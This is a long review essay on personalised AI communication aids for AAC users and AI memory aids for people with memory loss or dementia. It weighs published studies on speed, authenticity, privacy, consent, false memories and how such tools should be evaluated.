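A communication aid can personalise its suggestions if users tell it about the situation. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes Speak Ease, a system in which users specify whom they are talking to and choose one of six moods. They then enter text, emojis or unclear speech, and a language model proposes clear sentences. In the paper's example, a man wants to say he would like pizza. If he has chosen "friend" and "sad", one suggestion has him call the friend "dude" and say that pizza might cheer him up.

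Four speech-language pathologists, who help people choose and learn to use communication aids, tried and discussed Speak Ease. No AAC users took part in the evaluation. The pathologists liked having several ways to enter a message, but one pointed out that typing is sometimes faster than reading suggestions. Another thought only a very capable user could plan the tone of a message and adjust the settings first. The pathologists considered these steps more realistic for an email to a doctor than for a live conversation. Speak Ease did not yet draw on past conversations, though the developers planned to add this.

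SPICA, developed at the University at Buffalo, does use personal records. Murali (2026), in a master's report titled *SPICA*, explains how it prepares a reply:

1. Software divides the user's journals, messages and life stories into passages of one or two sentences, and groups them into seven broad topics such as family or medical experiences.
2. A separate profile card records the person's preferred tone, usual length of reply and topics to avoid.
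3. When someone asks the user a question, speech recognition transcribes it (which raises the issue of that person's consent), and the system looks for relevant passages.
4. A language model writes three possible replies. The user picks one or asks the other person to clarify.

The choice also changes what the system retrieves later. Each passage has a salience score, *s*, between 0 and 1. After each choice, the system updates the scores:

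$$s_{\text{used}} \leftarrow (1-\beta)s + \beta \qquad\qquad s_{\text{unused}} \leftarrow (1-\gamma)s$$

Suppose β is 0.2, γ is 0.05, and a man's passages about his football team and his sister both start with a score of 0.5. If he picks a football reply ten times in a row, the football passage rises to about 0.95 and the one about his sister falls to 0.30. The system prioritises topics with high scores, so it becomes more likely to draw on football next time.

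A user who chooses replies about football may like talking about it. But choosing a reply takes effort, and correcting one takes more, so the user may also have settled for one that was close enough. Murali acknowledges that users may accept imperfect replies for this reason. SPICA therefore has the same problem as a feed that learns from clicks, which is that users' choices may not reflect what they want.

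In tests of SPICA with 205 synthetic users, personalisation made replies 20–25% better supported by the user's records and reduced invented content by about 30–35%. The researchers also tested it with one real user, a man with spastic quadriplegia who normally communicates at 7 to 10 words a minute. Replies took about 10 seconds on average, whereas he would need at least a minute to type ten words himself. Two experts rated the replies' authenticity 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5, and the person he was talking to rated it 3.6.

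The man could answer only yes or no when asked if he was satisfied, so other people gave the detailed ratings of whether SPICA sounded like him. Some replies contained swearing or formality that didn't suit him, and repeatedly choosing among options tired him. The researchers planned an unpersonalised conversation for comparison, but Murali gives no human ratings for it, so the trial can't show how much the personal records helped.

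### Recording seven months of one man's speech

*I, Robot?* gives the most detailed account of living with such a system. Its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has used AAC full-time for more than ten years. He usually types in large letters on his phone and shows people the screen. From November 2024 to May 2025, he used an app that saved everything he typed in face-to-face conversations, but not what others said to him. It collected 19,764 messages, averaging 8.5 words each.

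Unlike speech, the app kept a record of what he said, and knowing this changed how he talked. Within two weeks he noticed that he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman, though he hadn't decided to. With close friends he sometimes held back a remark because he didn't want the model to learn it, and once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour.

He then removed messages he didn't want to disclose, since training the model meant uploading them to OpenAI. An automatic filter removed another 269 that it classed as offensive. Besides wanting privacy, he didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, and preferred to keep those for himself.

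The team fine-tuned several language models on his messages. They cut each message after every word and trained the models to complete it, for example by following "hello, how" with "are you?" Standard accuracy scores didn't show which model sounded like him, so he compared their completions himself. He chose GPT-4.1-mini, which best matched his mixture of English and Spanish. Training it cost about $120.

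The model had therefore learned from a more guarded version of him. Weinberg and colleagues point out that people are most likely to censor humour and changes of style, the things a personalised model most needs to learn. They also worry that over a longer period a system might pull its user toward the idealised self the user has presented to it.

### What he accepted in three months of daily use

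From June to August 2025, the app offered to complete his messages as he typed. When he pressed the space bar after a word, a suggestion appeared in grey text. He could tap to accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

He accepted 153 suggestions while composing 6,564 messages, or fewer than two a day. The average accepted suggestion gave him 7.5 words. If his messages were as long as before, the share of his words that came from the model was

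$$\frac{153 \times 7.5}{6{,}564 \times 8.5} \approx \frac{1{,}148}{55{,}794} \approx 2\%$$

The accepted suggestions made him faster, according to Weinberg and colleagues, but they can't have made him much faster overall. They saved him at most about 2% of his typing, and he also spent time reading suggestions he rejected.

Yet he rated the suggestions 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, because a few came at moments that mattered to him. On a visit to a technology company's research lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totalling 74 words, and felt they helped him "shine". The model could explain his research in his own mix of English and Spanish. When a colleague didn't know what a knish was, it supplied a definition that included "basically" and "stuff", as his explanations often do. In an empanada shop it suggested "doradito", a word absent from the training data that Argentines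 use for nicely browned pizza crust.

Suggestions were much less useful when he was in a hurry or discussing something technical. While helping a friend fix computer code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which gave him five words. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130. He needed to ask short, exact questions about queues and laptops, and the suggestions got in his way. Because the model ran on a remote server, he also had to turn it off on a camping trip with no phone signal.

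He also noticed that the model kept steering conversations toward familiar subjects and phrases. In mixed conversations, it sometimes offered a useful completion about work but more often brought up things he hadn't intended to discuss. This may be because the trained model fitted his old messages much more closely than messages the researchers had held back for testing.

This is the experience of one person, who also helped design the app, choose the model and judge the results. He has only minor motor disabilities and can type and tap accurately. Someone who takes four seconds per keystroke might accept far more suggestions, including ones that don't quite say what they mean. Weinberg and colleagues don't claim that his experience is typical. It is valuable because a shorter laboratory study would probably have missed much of it, such as the evening he went back to his old app.

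### Private details in the wrong company

Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on keeping information within the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss symptoms with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. A model trained on all of a person's conversations mixes these settings. While Weinberg was telling someone about his family's history, the model filled in accurate details that he had mentioned only once or twice. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting about the weekend.

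These suggestions caused trouble even when Weinberg did not accept them. People often read his screen as he types, so they saw the suggestions too and sometimes mistook them for what he was about to say. One friend told him that he now always wondered whether he was talking to Weinberg or to the AI.

One remedy is to tell the system who is present and what kind of conversation it is. The team tried labelling each message with its mood or intent, but gave up because marking a remark as sarcastic before showing it spoiled the sarcasm, and marking it afterwards meant missing the other person's reaction. Someone who is angry with their partner also won't want to select "angry" and "partner" before replying. Weinberg and colleagues suggest automatic labels that the user can correct, or separate models for different settings. Either might keep religion out of a work meeting, but the software would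 have to monitor the user's social life more closely.

Many AAC users might not accept that. In *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024) interviewed 12 autistic adults. Six said they would never want an app to personalise itself automatically, and none was comfortable with one that always recorded conversations word for word. Some would accept recording if they controlled when it happened and could delete items. The group was small, young and entirely white, and most used AAC part-time, so the proportions may not apply to others. But what they objected to is close to what Weinberg experienced after agreeing to be recorded.

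Refusing leaves the user with a less personal aid. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) point out in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the AAC company AssistiveWare, that AAC users often have unusual vocabularies. A general model is therefore likely to suggest words they wouldn't use. Training the model on their own messages helps, but it may later reveal what those messages contained.

### Why keystrokes saved is a poor target

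Helping someone say what they want involves several goals. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in AAC conversation as taking part on time, remaining the author of one's words and still being recognisable as oneself. These goals can conflict, for example when a man who types with his eyes is asked about his weekend and wants to say "My sister was in hospital".

| | Selections | Time at 4 seconds each | Says what he meant |
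|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling it out | 25 | 100 seconds | Yes |
| Typing initials and choosing a sentence | 6 | 24 seconds | Yes, if it is among the options |
| Choosing the ready-made reply "Quiet, thanks" | 1 | 4 seconds | No |

A system judged only by keystrokes saved would score highest by getting him to choose the last option. The log would also record that he accepted the suggestion, so a system that learns from his choices would be more likely to offer it again.

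He might sometimes prefer the quick reply, such as when a stranger in a lift asks the question. Earlier research by Weinberg found that AAC users would give up some control over their words to make a joke in time. With a doctor, the same person might rather take two minutes and get every word right. No fixed balance between speed and accuracy suits both conversations, which is a reason to let users adjust it, as long as this doesn't give them one more thing to operate.

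In the workshop paper *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest judging these systems on more than typing speed, because a high speed can hide the loss of a person's own voice. They would also count how often users correct a suggestion and how often they let an imperfect one stand, and check whether a message achieved its purpose, such as getting the right order in a café. Users could review their logs and rate how well each message expressed what they meant and how much control they had over it.

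Frisch and colleagues also criticise the usual laboratory test, in which people copy set phrases. Copying makes errors easy to count, but in conversation users have to put their own thoughts into words. The difference affected SpeakFaster's results, in which phone users looked faster when copying and slower when composing. Frisch and colleagues suggest letting people write freely and asking them to include names or other words that the system is unlikely to predict.

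AAC users have not yet tested these proposals. Reviewing logs would require the user to let the app record everything, which led Weinberg to censor himself. As a compromise, the app could ask the user to rate a few messages soon after the conversation, then delete the messages. The ratings would be less complete, but the speech they cover might be more natural.

Measurements taken on the device also won't show how listeners react. One man interviewed by Beneteau and colleagues said that after he gave major speeches, people asked how the "so called machine" had known what to say. Another said that bank staff had hung up on him because they thought he was an AI. Neither needed AI to write their words. If aids begin to write more of what users say, listeners may become more doubtful, even when the user has typed every word.

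### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Suggestions can also affect what people think. Weinberg and colleagues cite controlled experiments, including one by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted both the views people expressed and those they held afterwards. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made writing more Western in style and less culturally distinctive.

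These experiments studied writing assistance in general, and the effect on AAC users could be stronger. Someone who writes an essay with a slanted assistant can still discuss the subject in their own words, but if the assistant supplies suggestions for an AAC device, its slant can also affect what the user says in conversation. Rejecting its suggestions takes effort that some users can barely spare. Once the device has spoken a suggested opinion, friends will respond to it as the user's own, and it may be awkward to take back.

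On the other hand, Weinberg rejected almost everything the model offered, and people who use suggestions every day may learn to ignore them. With users' agreement, researchers could test this by varying which side of a minor question the suggestions favour, such as which of two films to see, and then asking for each person's view with the suggestions turned off.

Training a model on someone's own speech doesn't remove the problem. The original model's habits may remain, and its suggestions also reflect the person's old opinions. Someone who has left a church, for example, might keep seeing completions written as if they still attend. In Weinberg's diary, the model returned to familiar topics and his religious background, which suggests that this could happen.

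Fluent writing help can also weaken people's sense that their words are their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) examines this problem for writers in general. Weinberg and colleagues cite research by Fiona Draxler and colleagues in which personalising AI-written text did not by itself make people feel that it was theirs. People felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text.

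### Accepting one word at a time

Weinberg's app gave him that influence by letting him accept part of a suggestion. If it offered twelve words and the first four were right, he could tap the fourth and continue in his own words. He accepted a whole suggestion 114 times and part of one 39 times. He most often accepted a single word. He rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.9 out of 5.

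Accepting a suggested sentence only up to a chosen word lets the user leave out the rest if it isn't what they meant. The user and anyone watching the screen can still read the whole suggestion, so this offers little protection if reading an opinion is enough to shift someone's view. It also requires precise tapping. For someone who controls a device with a single switch, selecting the fourth word of a twelve-word suggestion might take several presses, and accepting the whole suggestion could be easier.

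SpeakFaster keeps the user in control by offering only words that start with the letters the user typed, so the user must have a sentence in mind before the system can finish it. SPICA instead proposes content for the user to choose from, which is faster but leaves more of the writing to the software. One device could offer both methods, with ready-made replies for small talk and typed initials for conversations in which the exact words matter.

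Showing suggestions only when the person wants them may also help. Weinberg found them distracting when he knew what he wanted to say, as in an argument about politics, but useful when he was still working it out. His team suggests using typing speed and pauses to tell the difference. For many AAC users, though, a pause could equally mean tiredness or trouble hitting a key. A button to request a suggestion would be more reliable, but it would add a keystroke.

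### People who are still learning language

Every safeguard so far depends on the user being able to read a suggestion and recognise when it is wrong. Many AAC users can't yet do this, partly because schools don't consistently teach them to read and write. Zisk and Niemeijer compare the problem to using a calculator without knowing enough arithmetic to notice a wrong answer. They think language models mainly suit people who read fluently and find typing physically hard, because checking suggestions can replace some of their typing. Their company sells AAC apps, so they have an interest in the debate, but here they advise caution about a feature it could sell.

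A child may choose the picture for "dog" to say that the dog was frightening, and the device may say "I'd love to take the dog for a walk this afternoon." The child can't easily correct the sentence, and the adults may take it as evidence of what the child likes. If the system learns from the exchange, it will be more likely to suggest walks. The child also misses a chance to practise putting two words together. Even rearranging the pictures automatically can do harm, because users learn the movements that lead to each word, much as typists learn a keyboard.

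People who use symbols already depend on others for their vocabulary. One pathologist whom Xu and colleagues interviewed said that people who cannot spell are "at the mercy" of the words someone else gives them. The group compared AI suggestions to facilitated communication, in which a helper physically supports a disabled person's typing. That technique is controversial because the helper may be the real author. One pathologist, whose client had wanted vocabulary for describing a legal incident, worried that a court would question whether an AI had led the conversation.

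One proposal is to filter out vocabulary for sensitive subjects such as abuse, so that the system cannot generate an accusation the user did not intend. But a person who can use only the words on the device would then have no way to report abuse. A safer rule would be to keep those words permanently available for the user to select, but prevent the software from suggesting them or building sentences around them. Such a report would take longer to compose, but it would be much clearer who had written it.

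## Personalised memory aids

People who use a memory aid often can't check its answers because they have forgotten the information it provides, whereas people who use a communication aid can usually tell whether a suggested sentence matches what they mean. Some memory aids supply a fact, such as where the user left the keys. Others prompt an action, such as turning off the stove, or help people relive events from their past. Each function needs its own test, since an app that reliably helps people find their keys may not help someone remember last week's birthday party.

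An early example is SenseCam, a small wearable camera that automatically took hundreds of photographs a day. *Improving autobiographical episodic memory, quality of life, and sense of self* (Chang, Hong and Barense, 2026) summarises studies of people with Alzheimer's disease, brain injuries and other causes of memory loss. Looking through SenseCam's photographs helped them remember recent events better than alternatives such as a written diary. But the studies were small, and going through so many photographs every day took a long time and added to carers' work. Newer aids are designed to save that effort by searching the records for the user or choosing a few cues.

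### Recalling what somebody said

REMORA, a voice-based assistant from Salim Habib University in Karachi, records speech instead of pictures and runs on an ordinary phone or in a web browser. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, describe how it works:

1. The user records a conversation with the consent of the people present. The screen shows throughout that the app is recording.
2. Software transcribes the speech, works out who said what, and divides the transcript into short segments.
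3. A language model picks out what someone may need later, such as appointments, instructions, names and the places where people put things. It stores each item as a record containing the time, the speaker, the original words, a summary and a link to the source.
4. When the user asks a question, the system searches the records by matching words, by similar meaning, by the people and things they are connected to, and by how recent they are.
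5. A language model answers from the best-ranked records only and shows which conversation the answer came from. If the records don't contain an answer, it should say that the memory is not available.

The four searches score records on different scales, so REMORA combines their rankings instead of their scores:

$$S(m) = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{60 + r_s(m)}$$

Here *r* is the position of record *m* in the list that search *s* returns. A search that doesn't return *m* adds nothing to *m*'s total.

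Suppose a man asks, "What did the pharmacist say about my medicine?" The pharmacist's actual words were "One tablet after dinner, never on an empty stomach", which include neither "pharmacist" nor "medicine". With invented rankings, three of his records might score as follows:

| Record | Words | Meaning | Connections | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, last week: "One tablet after dinner…" | – | 2nd | 1st | 30th | 0.0436 |
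| Pharmacist, yesterday: "We close early on Friday" | – | 50th | 2nd | 8th | 0.0399 |
| Son, two months ago: "I left the cough medicine in your bathroom" | 1st | 1st | – | 400th | 0.0350 |

A search by words or by meaning alone would have put the cough medicine first. The right record ranks first because it is connected to the pharmacist and also scores fairly well on meaning and recency. REMORA would answer "One tablet after dinner" and link to last week's conversation.

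If the pharmacist had never mentioned the tablets, the searches would still return the other two records, because something always comes top of a list. The combined score doesn't reveal the problem either. A record in first place earns 1/61 from that search whether it answers the question exactly or is just the closest of several irrelevant ones. REMORA therefore relies on the language model to notice that the records contain no answer. Jawaid and colleagues want to add a minimum score, so that refusing no longer depends on the model. To be of much use, that minimum would have to apply to the original similarity scores and not to the combined rankings.

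REMORA users can read, correct and delete their records. Early versions spread each record across three databases, and if a deletion failed in one, the app could still find a memory the user thought they had deleted. The team moved everything into a single database so that deleting a record also deletes everything REMORA has derived from it. They have not yet checked whether outside companies that process the speech keep copies in their logs.

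A source link shows that an answer matches the record, but the record may be wrong. In tests on public recordings of people reading English aloud, REMORA's transcription had an error rate of 5.7% for clear speech, 10.0% with a slight echo and 10.6% in heavy noise. Most errors were wrong words, not missing ones. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript will look complete and the answer will agree with it. The stored transcript, which Jawaid and colleagues see as a defence against such errors, contains the same mistake, so the user would need to hear the original recording to catch it.

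### REMORA's survey and pilot

Jawaid and colleagues surveyed 50 people before testing REMORA. Asked how often they forgot important points from conversations, 46 chose "sometimes" or "always", but the only other option was "never". In answer to another question, 46 said they were at least slightly concerned about privacy. Even so, 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether they would be comfortable with an app or wearable device that listened to their conversations with consent. The researchers recruited largely through one institution, and 22 respondents thought the app would help most in discussions with teachers or mentors, so the results may not reflect the views of older people with failing memories.

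Ten people who said they had memory difficulties then tried the app. They recorded short scripted conversations and later asked it about details such as a name, an appointment or where someone had put an object. The app usually retrieved the right memory when asked a direct question, and participants found short answers easier to use. Background noise and people talking over one another caused problems.

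Each session also included a question about something nobody had said, but the researchers did not measure how often REMORA correctly refused to answer. They have since written a 250-question test, in which 70 questions have no answer in the recorded conversations, but have not yet reported the results. It is therefore still unknown how often REMORA answers correctly, or invents an answer when it should refuse.

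### Help during a conversation

Memoro, an earlier assistant, gives short answers through a headset while the user is talking to someone. It can also infer from the conversation what the user is trying to remember, so the user doesn't have to ask. Jawaid and colleagues report that Memoro made people more confident in their recall without making conversations worse. This is encouraging, but greater confidence doesn't mean more accurate recall, and an assistant that guesses the question can also give a wrong answer by guessing incorrectly.

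REMORA can also offer cues the user hasn't asked for, under stricter rules. It is meant to stay silent if it can't tell what the user needs, if it finds no relevant record, or if the cue would repeat what someone has just said or reveal aloud something another person told the user. Jawaid and colleagues would rather it spoke too rarely than too often, because people switch off assistants that keep interrupting. The pilot did not measure how well these rules work.

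### Finding lost objects at home

MemPal answers questions about objects. The user first walks around the house wearing a camera at the neck and naming each room. Then, whenever their hands come into view, a language model that can interpret images writes a short note of what the user is holding, what they are doing and what is nearby. Someone who later asks "Pal, where are my keys?" might hear that the keys were last seen in the kitchen near the stove. If MemPal has no note of the object, it replies "I'm not sure."

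Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested MemPal with 15 people aged 62 to 96 in their own homes. Participants put 20 objects in different places, hiding half of them. About 40 minutes later, they looked for some with no help, some with MemPal's spoken answers and some with pictures from the camera. They had up to three minutes for each object.

Participants found 81% of the objects without help and 97% with MemPal's spoken answers. With MemPal, they also searched fewer rooms (an average of 1.1, compared with 1.9 without help). But the 97% excludes the 28% of cases in which MemPal gave a wrong answer or none. When the researchers included those cases, the difference in objects found was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.054), though participants still searched fewer rooms.

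Someone deciding whether to wear the current version of MemPal needs the result with its mistakes included, because a wrong answer can send them to the wrong room. The result without the mistakes shows how useful a perfect version might be. Eight of the 15 participants had normal cognitive ability and only three had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that doesn't yet prevent independent living. People with dementia might find it harder to recover from a wrong answer.

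Pictures worked about as well as speech when they showed the right place (95% found), and they also let the user see whether the object is really there. However, the system then has to keep images of the inside of someone's home. MemPal avoids this by storing only text, which protects privacy but makes its answers harder to check. The prototype still sent images to an outside company's model to produce the text.

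### Prompting an action

An aid that prompts actions has to detect what the user is doing and give the reminder at the right moment. MemPal's developers also tested this in 11 of the homes, with reminders about things such as whether the user had turned off the stove. Of 33 reminders, 28 were correct, one was about the wrong activity, and in four cases the system didn't detect the activity. People who depend on such reminders may assume the stove is off if they don't get one.

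CrossSense, software for smart glasses, guides people through whole tasks. In March 2026 it won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia. Alzheimer's Society's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion* explains that the software's spoken assistant, Wispy, can recognise a mug and talk the wearer through making tea. Wispy learns how each person does things and adapts as their dementia progresses. It often asks a question, such as what the wearer would like to do with the mug, instead of giving an instruction. Without such questions, an assistant that has learned someone's routine could guide them to make tea when they want coffee.

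The best-known result comes from a test with 23 pairs of people with dementia and their carers. Participants correctly named 46% of household items without the glasses, according to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026). The figure usually quoted with the glasses on is 82%. The more cautious prize announcement gives no percentages and mentions improvements in "some users'" ability to name objects.

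The glasses may have supplied the answers in the test, because the app uses words and voice reminders to connect objects with their names, according to Join Dementia Research, a British service that matches volunteers with studies. Someone who reads "kettle" beside a kettle and says the word has received useful help, but that doesn't show that their memory has improved. Naming a kettle is also only a small part of making tea safely. An independent repeat would be valuable because Julia Simner, who led the test, was the project's lead scientist from the beginning, according to the University of Sussex.

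The Optimist Daily also reports that gains continued after people took the glasses off. That would be better evidence of a change in memory, although people also get better at naming objects with practice. Researchers could separate the effect of the glasses from that of practice by having a second group practise with the same objects but no glasses. In Longitude Prize on Dementia's *Dementia smart glasses turn “moonshot” into reality*, developer Szczepan Orlins says he hopes learning new associations, such as a colour for each familiar person, will help "ward off" some symptoms. Showing that it does would take a much longer trial.

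Alzheimer's Society's *'A friend in the house'* says that three years of trials involved 300 people with early-stage dementia and that three out of four people reported a significant improvement in quality of life. The article doesn't mention a comparison group, so, as with Therabot, some of the improvement may have come from expecting the tool to help.

The developers plan to start selling CrossSense in early 2027 for £1,000 plus £50 a month, a total of £1,600 in the first year. It needs Wi-Fi and is designed for use at home. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to use the glasses or ordinary aids such as written checklists, then count how many everyday tasks they completed without help and how many dangerous mistakes they made. A 2017 Cochrane review found no randomised trials of electronic memory aids for people with dementia that met its criteria.

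### Replaying recent events

Reminiscence therapy uses photographs, music and objects to help people with dementia talk about their lives. Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 Cochrane review that found small benefits for cognition and inconsistent effects on wellbeing. They think one reason may be that the therapy usually focuses on the distant past, which people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease often remember fairly well, even as they forget recent events.

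The HippoCamera app targets recent events. The user picks something to remember, such as lunch with a friend, records an eight-second spoken description and films for 24 seconds. The app plays the video at triple speed to match the length of the description, and combines the two into an eight-second cue. The user later watches these cues in short sessions. HippoCamera deliberately requires more effort than SenseCam, which takes photographs automatically, because paying close attention to an event should help people remember it.

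Chang and colleagues tested the app with G.F., a 79-year-old man with early-stage dementia who had been getting lost in his own home and sometimes didn't recognise his wife or son. Each day for 11 weeks, he aimed to record at least one event and watch at least two sessions of cues. The app hid some of his recordings so that the researchers could compare events he had reviewed with events he had only recorded. He remembered the reviewed events in more detail.

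He also reported better quality of life, higher life satisfaction and fewer symptoms of depression after the programme. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for memory, because the hidden recordings provided a comparison for his memory but not for how his mood would have changed without the app. The programme took place during the pandemic, when he had few activities, and it gave him a daily project and regular video meetings with a researcher. His family was also unusually supportive, and the researchers who tested the app had developed it.

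The memory result does fit earlier work. Chang and colleagues describe a previous study in which older adults recalled replayed events with more than 50% more detail than events they had only recorded. The benefit lasted at least three months after they stopped using the app. It is still unclear whether many people with dementia could keep up the daily routine, and for how long.

### AMPER's selection of stories

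AMPER is a tablet app designed to revive older memories in people with Alzheimer's disease. An animated character shows the user and a carer pictures, video and sound from a BBC archive, describes each item and asks a question to start a conversation. A language model wrote the descriptions and questions in advance, and people checked them before use. The app chooses material by spreading activation, a method based on a theory of how one memory brings up another (Wilson, Lim and colleagues, 2024, *Demonstration of the AMPER System for Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease*).

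The method treats decades, themes and archive items as points in a network, with links between related points. The user's age and interests activate some of the points, and each passes part of its activation along its links. The app shows the items with the most activation at the end. AMPER favours the years when the user was between 15 and 30, because people tend to remember an unusually large number of events from those years.

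For a man born in 1947 who likes football, a simplified version with invented numbers starts "1960s" and "sport" with an activation of 1 each. Both pass half of their activation to every linked item. A photograph of the 1966 World Cup gets 0.5 from each, for a total of 1. A 1960s pop concert and a 1990s football match get only 0.5 each, so the app chooses the World Cup photograph. The photograph then passes activation to similar items, perhaps a television programme from the same summer, so one story leads to the next.

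This personalisation is fairly shallow, since age and interests reveal little about a person's life. A BBC archive may contain few familiar scenes for someone who grew up in Lagos or Lahore. But AMPER asks the user and carer for feedback after each session and uses it to adjust later choices, which could correct some poor matches.

The AMPER trial would test whether even this much personalisation helps. It would randomly assign 20 people with Alzheimer's disease to the personalised app and 20 to a version that shows material at random. Both groups would use the same character in sessions with a carer at least twice a week for 12 weeks, so any difference between them should come from the personalisation. The main measures are the quality of the reminiscence sessions and participants' memory of their own lives, while quality of life and everyday functioning are secondary.

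The AMPER trial has no published results. Its registration, University of Strathclyde's *AMPER Proof of Concept Study*, still listed it as not yet enrolling in February 2026. With 20 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is far larger than the effect reminiscence therapy as a whole seems to produce. A null result would therefore not show that personalisation is useless.

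### False memories

Users can look up a historical date that a chatbot gets wrong, but someone who asks a memory aid what the doctor said last Tuesday may have no other record. As Jawaid and colleagues point out, they would have to check the answer against the memory that has failed. An invented instruction about tablets could also lead directly to harm.

People with ordinary memories can also absorb false details from a chatbot. In a 2024 experiment, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of the viewers questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as people who had no interview, and 1.7 times as many as those who answered a survey. The chatbot group still had as many false memories a week later.

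That experiment was designed to mislead people, but a memory aid could have a similar effect by accident if it makes a transcription error or wrongly guesses what the user is asking, and someone might hear the same error every time they ask. The experiment also misled people more through a conversation than through a survey, which suggests that the form of the answer matters. An aid that replays the pharmacist's own words is probably safer than one that chats about the visit.

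Refusing to answer also has risks. If a woman asks when her daughter last visited and hears that the memory isn't available, she may conclude that nobody has come. The daughter may have visited that morning while the app was off. A better reply would be that the app has no recording of a visit but was off for part of the day. Developers need to count both invented answers and failures to find real ones.

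Wrong records can also cause trouble between people. One family member told Maniar and colleagues that a relative "lies daily" about having things he doesn't have, and another described a mother-in-law who was sure someone had stolen her purse when it was in the closet. An accurate log could settle such arguments gently. But at its current accuracy, MemPal's log would sometimes contradict someone who was right, and the family might believe the device.

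### True memories that cause distress

An accurate answer can be cruel. Suppose a man with dementia asks where his wife is, and the aid finds a conversation about her funeral. It replies that she died in March and links to the source. He may hear the news as if for the first time, and again the next day when he asks the same question. REMORA's rules ensure that the records support an answer but don't account for how hearing it would affect the user.

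If the aid invented a comforting answer, it would lose the accuracy that makes it trustworthy. It could instead offer to call a relative, or ask the man to talk about his wife. While he is still able to decide, he and his family could record how he would like the aid to handle such questions. This would give him a form of control over the system's objective, exercised in advance because he knows he may not be able to adjust the settings later.

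Reminiscence apps face a similar problem. AMPER focuses on memories from the user's youth, which could include a war or a death as easily as a football match. HippoCamera lets users choose what to record, but a cheerful video of a friend may upset them after the friend dies. An app that learns only from how long people look at a picture could mistake distress for interest. Asking the user and carer how a session felt, as AMPER does, is a better guide.

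Maniar and colleagues suggest that future reminders could use synthesised voices of friends or family. A familiar voice might be easier to trust, but someone with dementia could go looking for the person who seemed to be speaking.

### Consent as memory fades

A person in the early stages of dementia can understand what a recording device does and agree to use it. Two years later, the same person may not remember agreeing or know why they are wearing a camera. Their earlier consent still matters, but it can't settle every later question about the device's use, especially if the software has gained new functions.

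MemPal's developers suggest that analysing the questions people ask it could help to diagnose dementia or depression. People who agreed to use the device to find their keys have not agreed to continuous medical testing, so the developers could ask again before adding each new use. Families could agree on dates to review the arrangement, and on signs that it should end, such as the person repeatedly taking the device off. The switch that stops recording needs to be simple enough to use without remembering a procedure.

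Twelve of MemPal's 15 participants were comfortable with their carers and doctors seeing the activity log. The other three said it depended on the circumstances. One didn't want constant monitoring but thought it would be necessary if her husband lived alone, depending on his "level of cognition". Another wanted to keep the log private for now and perhaps share it with doctors or carers later. A single setting chosen on the first day would suit neither of them, so a device could start with private records and ask before sharing each kind of information.

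Carers have interests of their own, and many are exhausted. The Alzheimer's Society's head of innovation says CrossSense supports them by reducing their day-to-day involvement. If a son no longer has to supervise every cup of tea, he may have more energy to sit and talk with his father, but he may also visit less. Both outcomes would look like successes in a trial that measured only the carer's workload, so researchers should also record how much time the people being cared for spend in company.

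Carers' judgements also affect the evidence, because people with advanced dementia may find questionnaires difficult. The AMPER trial will use weekly feedback from carers as well as data from the app. A carer who enjoys the sessions may rate them highly even if the person with dementia was tired or bored. Observing whether that person joins in, smiles or tries to leave would help check these ratings.

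### Other people in the recording

A memory aid also records the user's visitors, nurses and grandchildren. REMORA shows when it is recording, but a visitor can't see a message on a phone lying face down, and the user may forget to mention it. Some countries and American states also make it illegal to record a conversation without everyone's consent. The pilot used scripted conversations, so it avoided the problem, and Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their privacy protections with bystanders.

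People are uneasy enough about hidden recording to pay for help spotting smart glasses. In August 2026, Antizuck, a $3 app that looks for the Bluetooth signals of nearby smart glasses, ranked third among paid iPhone apps. Pero (2026), in *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic*, found that it worked at least some of the time. People who don't know that CrossSense glasses are a dementia aid might therefore be suspicious of someone wearing them.

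Visitors' consent also doesn't cover every use of their words. A neighbour who mentions her divorce over tea may not mind her friend remembering it, but may object if the friend's son reads it in a log. Communication aids raise the same problem of contextual integrity, but here most of the private details may belong to other people. A device could store only what the user needs, such as "Neighbour will bring the shopping on Thursday", and discard the rest of the conversation, but the user would then have no original words to check the note against.

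### Whether reliance weakens memory

People who can always ask where their keys are may stop trying to remember. Nobody has followed users of these AI memory aids long enough to find out, and Maniar and colleagues call for a long-term study of over-reliance. The risk probably depends on how an aid works. HippoCamera makes people pay attention to an event and then practise remembering it, and in the earlier study the benefit outlasted the use of the app. MemPal and REMORA supply the answer, so the user gets no practice in recalling it.

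A memory aid might also encourage people to use their own memory. A few participants thought wearing MemPal would make them more aware of where they put things. Doctors and speech therapists suggested turning its records into a quiz, so that the user tries to remember before hearing the answer. A quiz might suit someone with mild difficulties and time to spare, but it would frustrate someone who is late for an appointment or whose memory can no longer benefit from practice.

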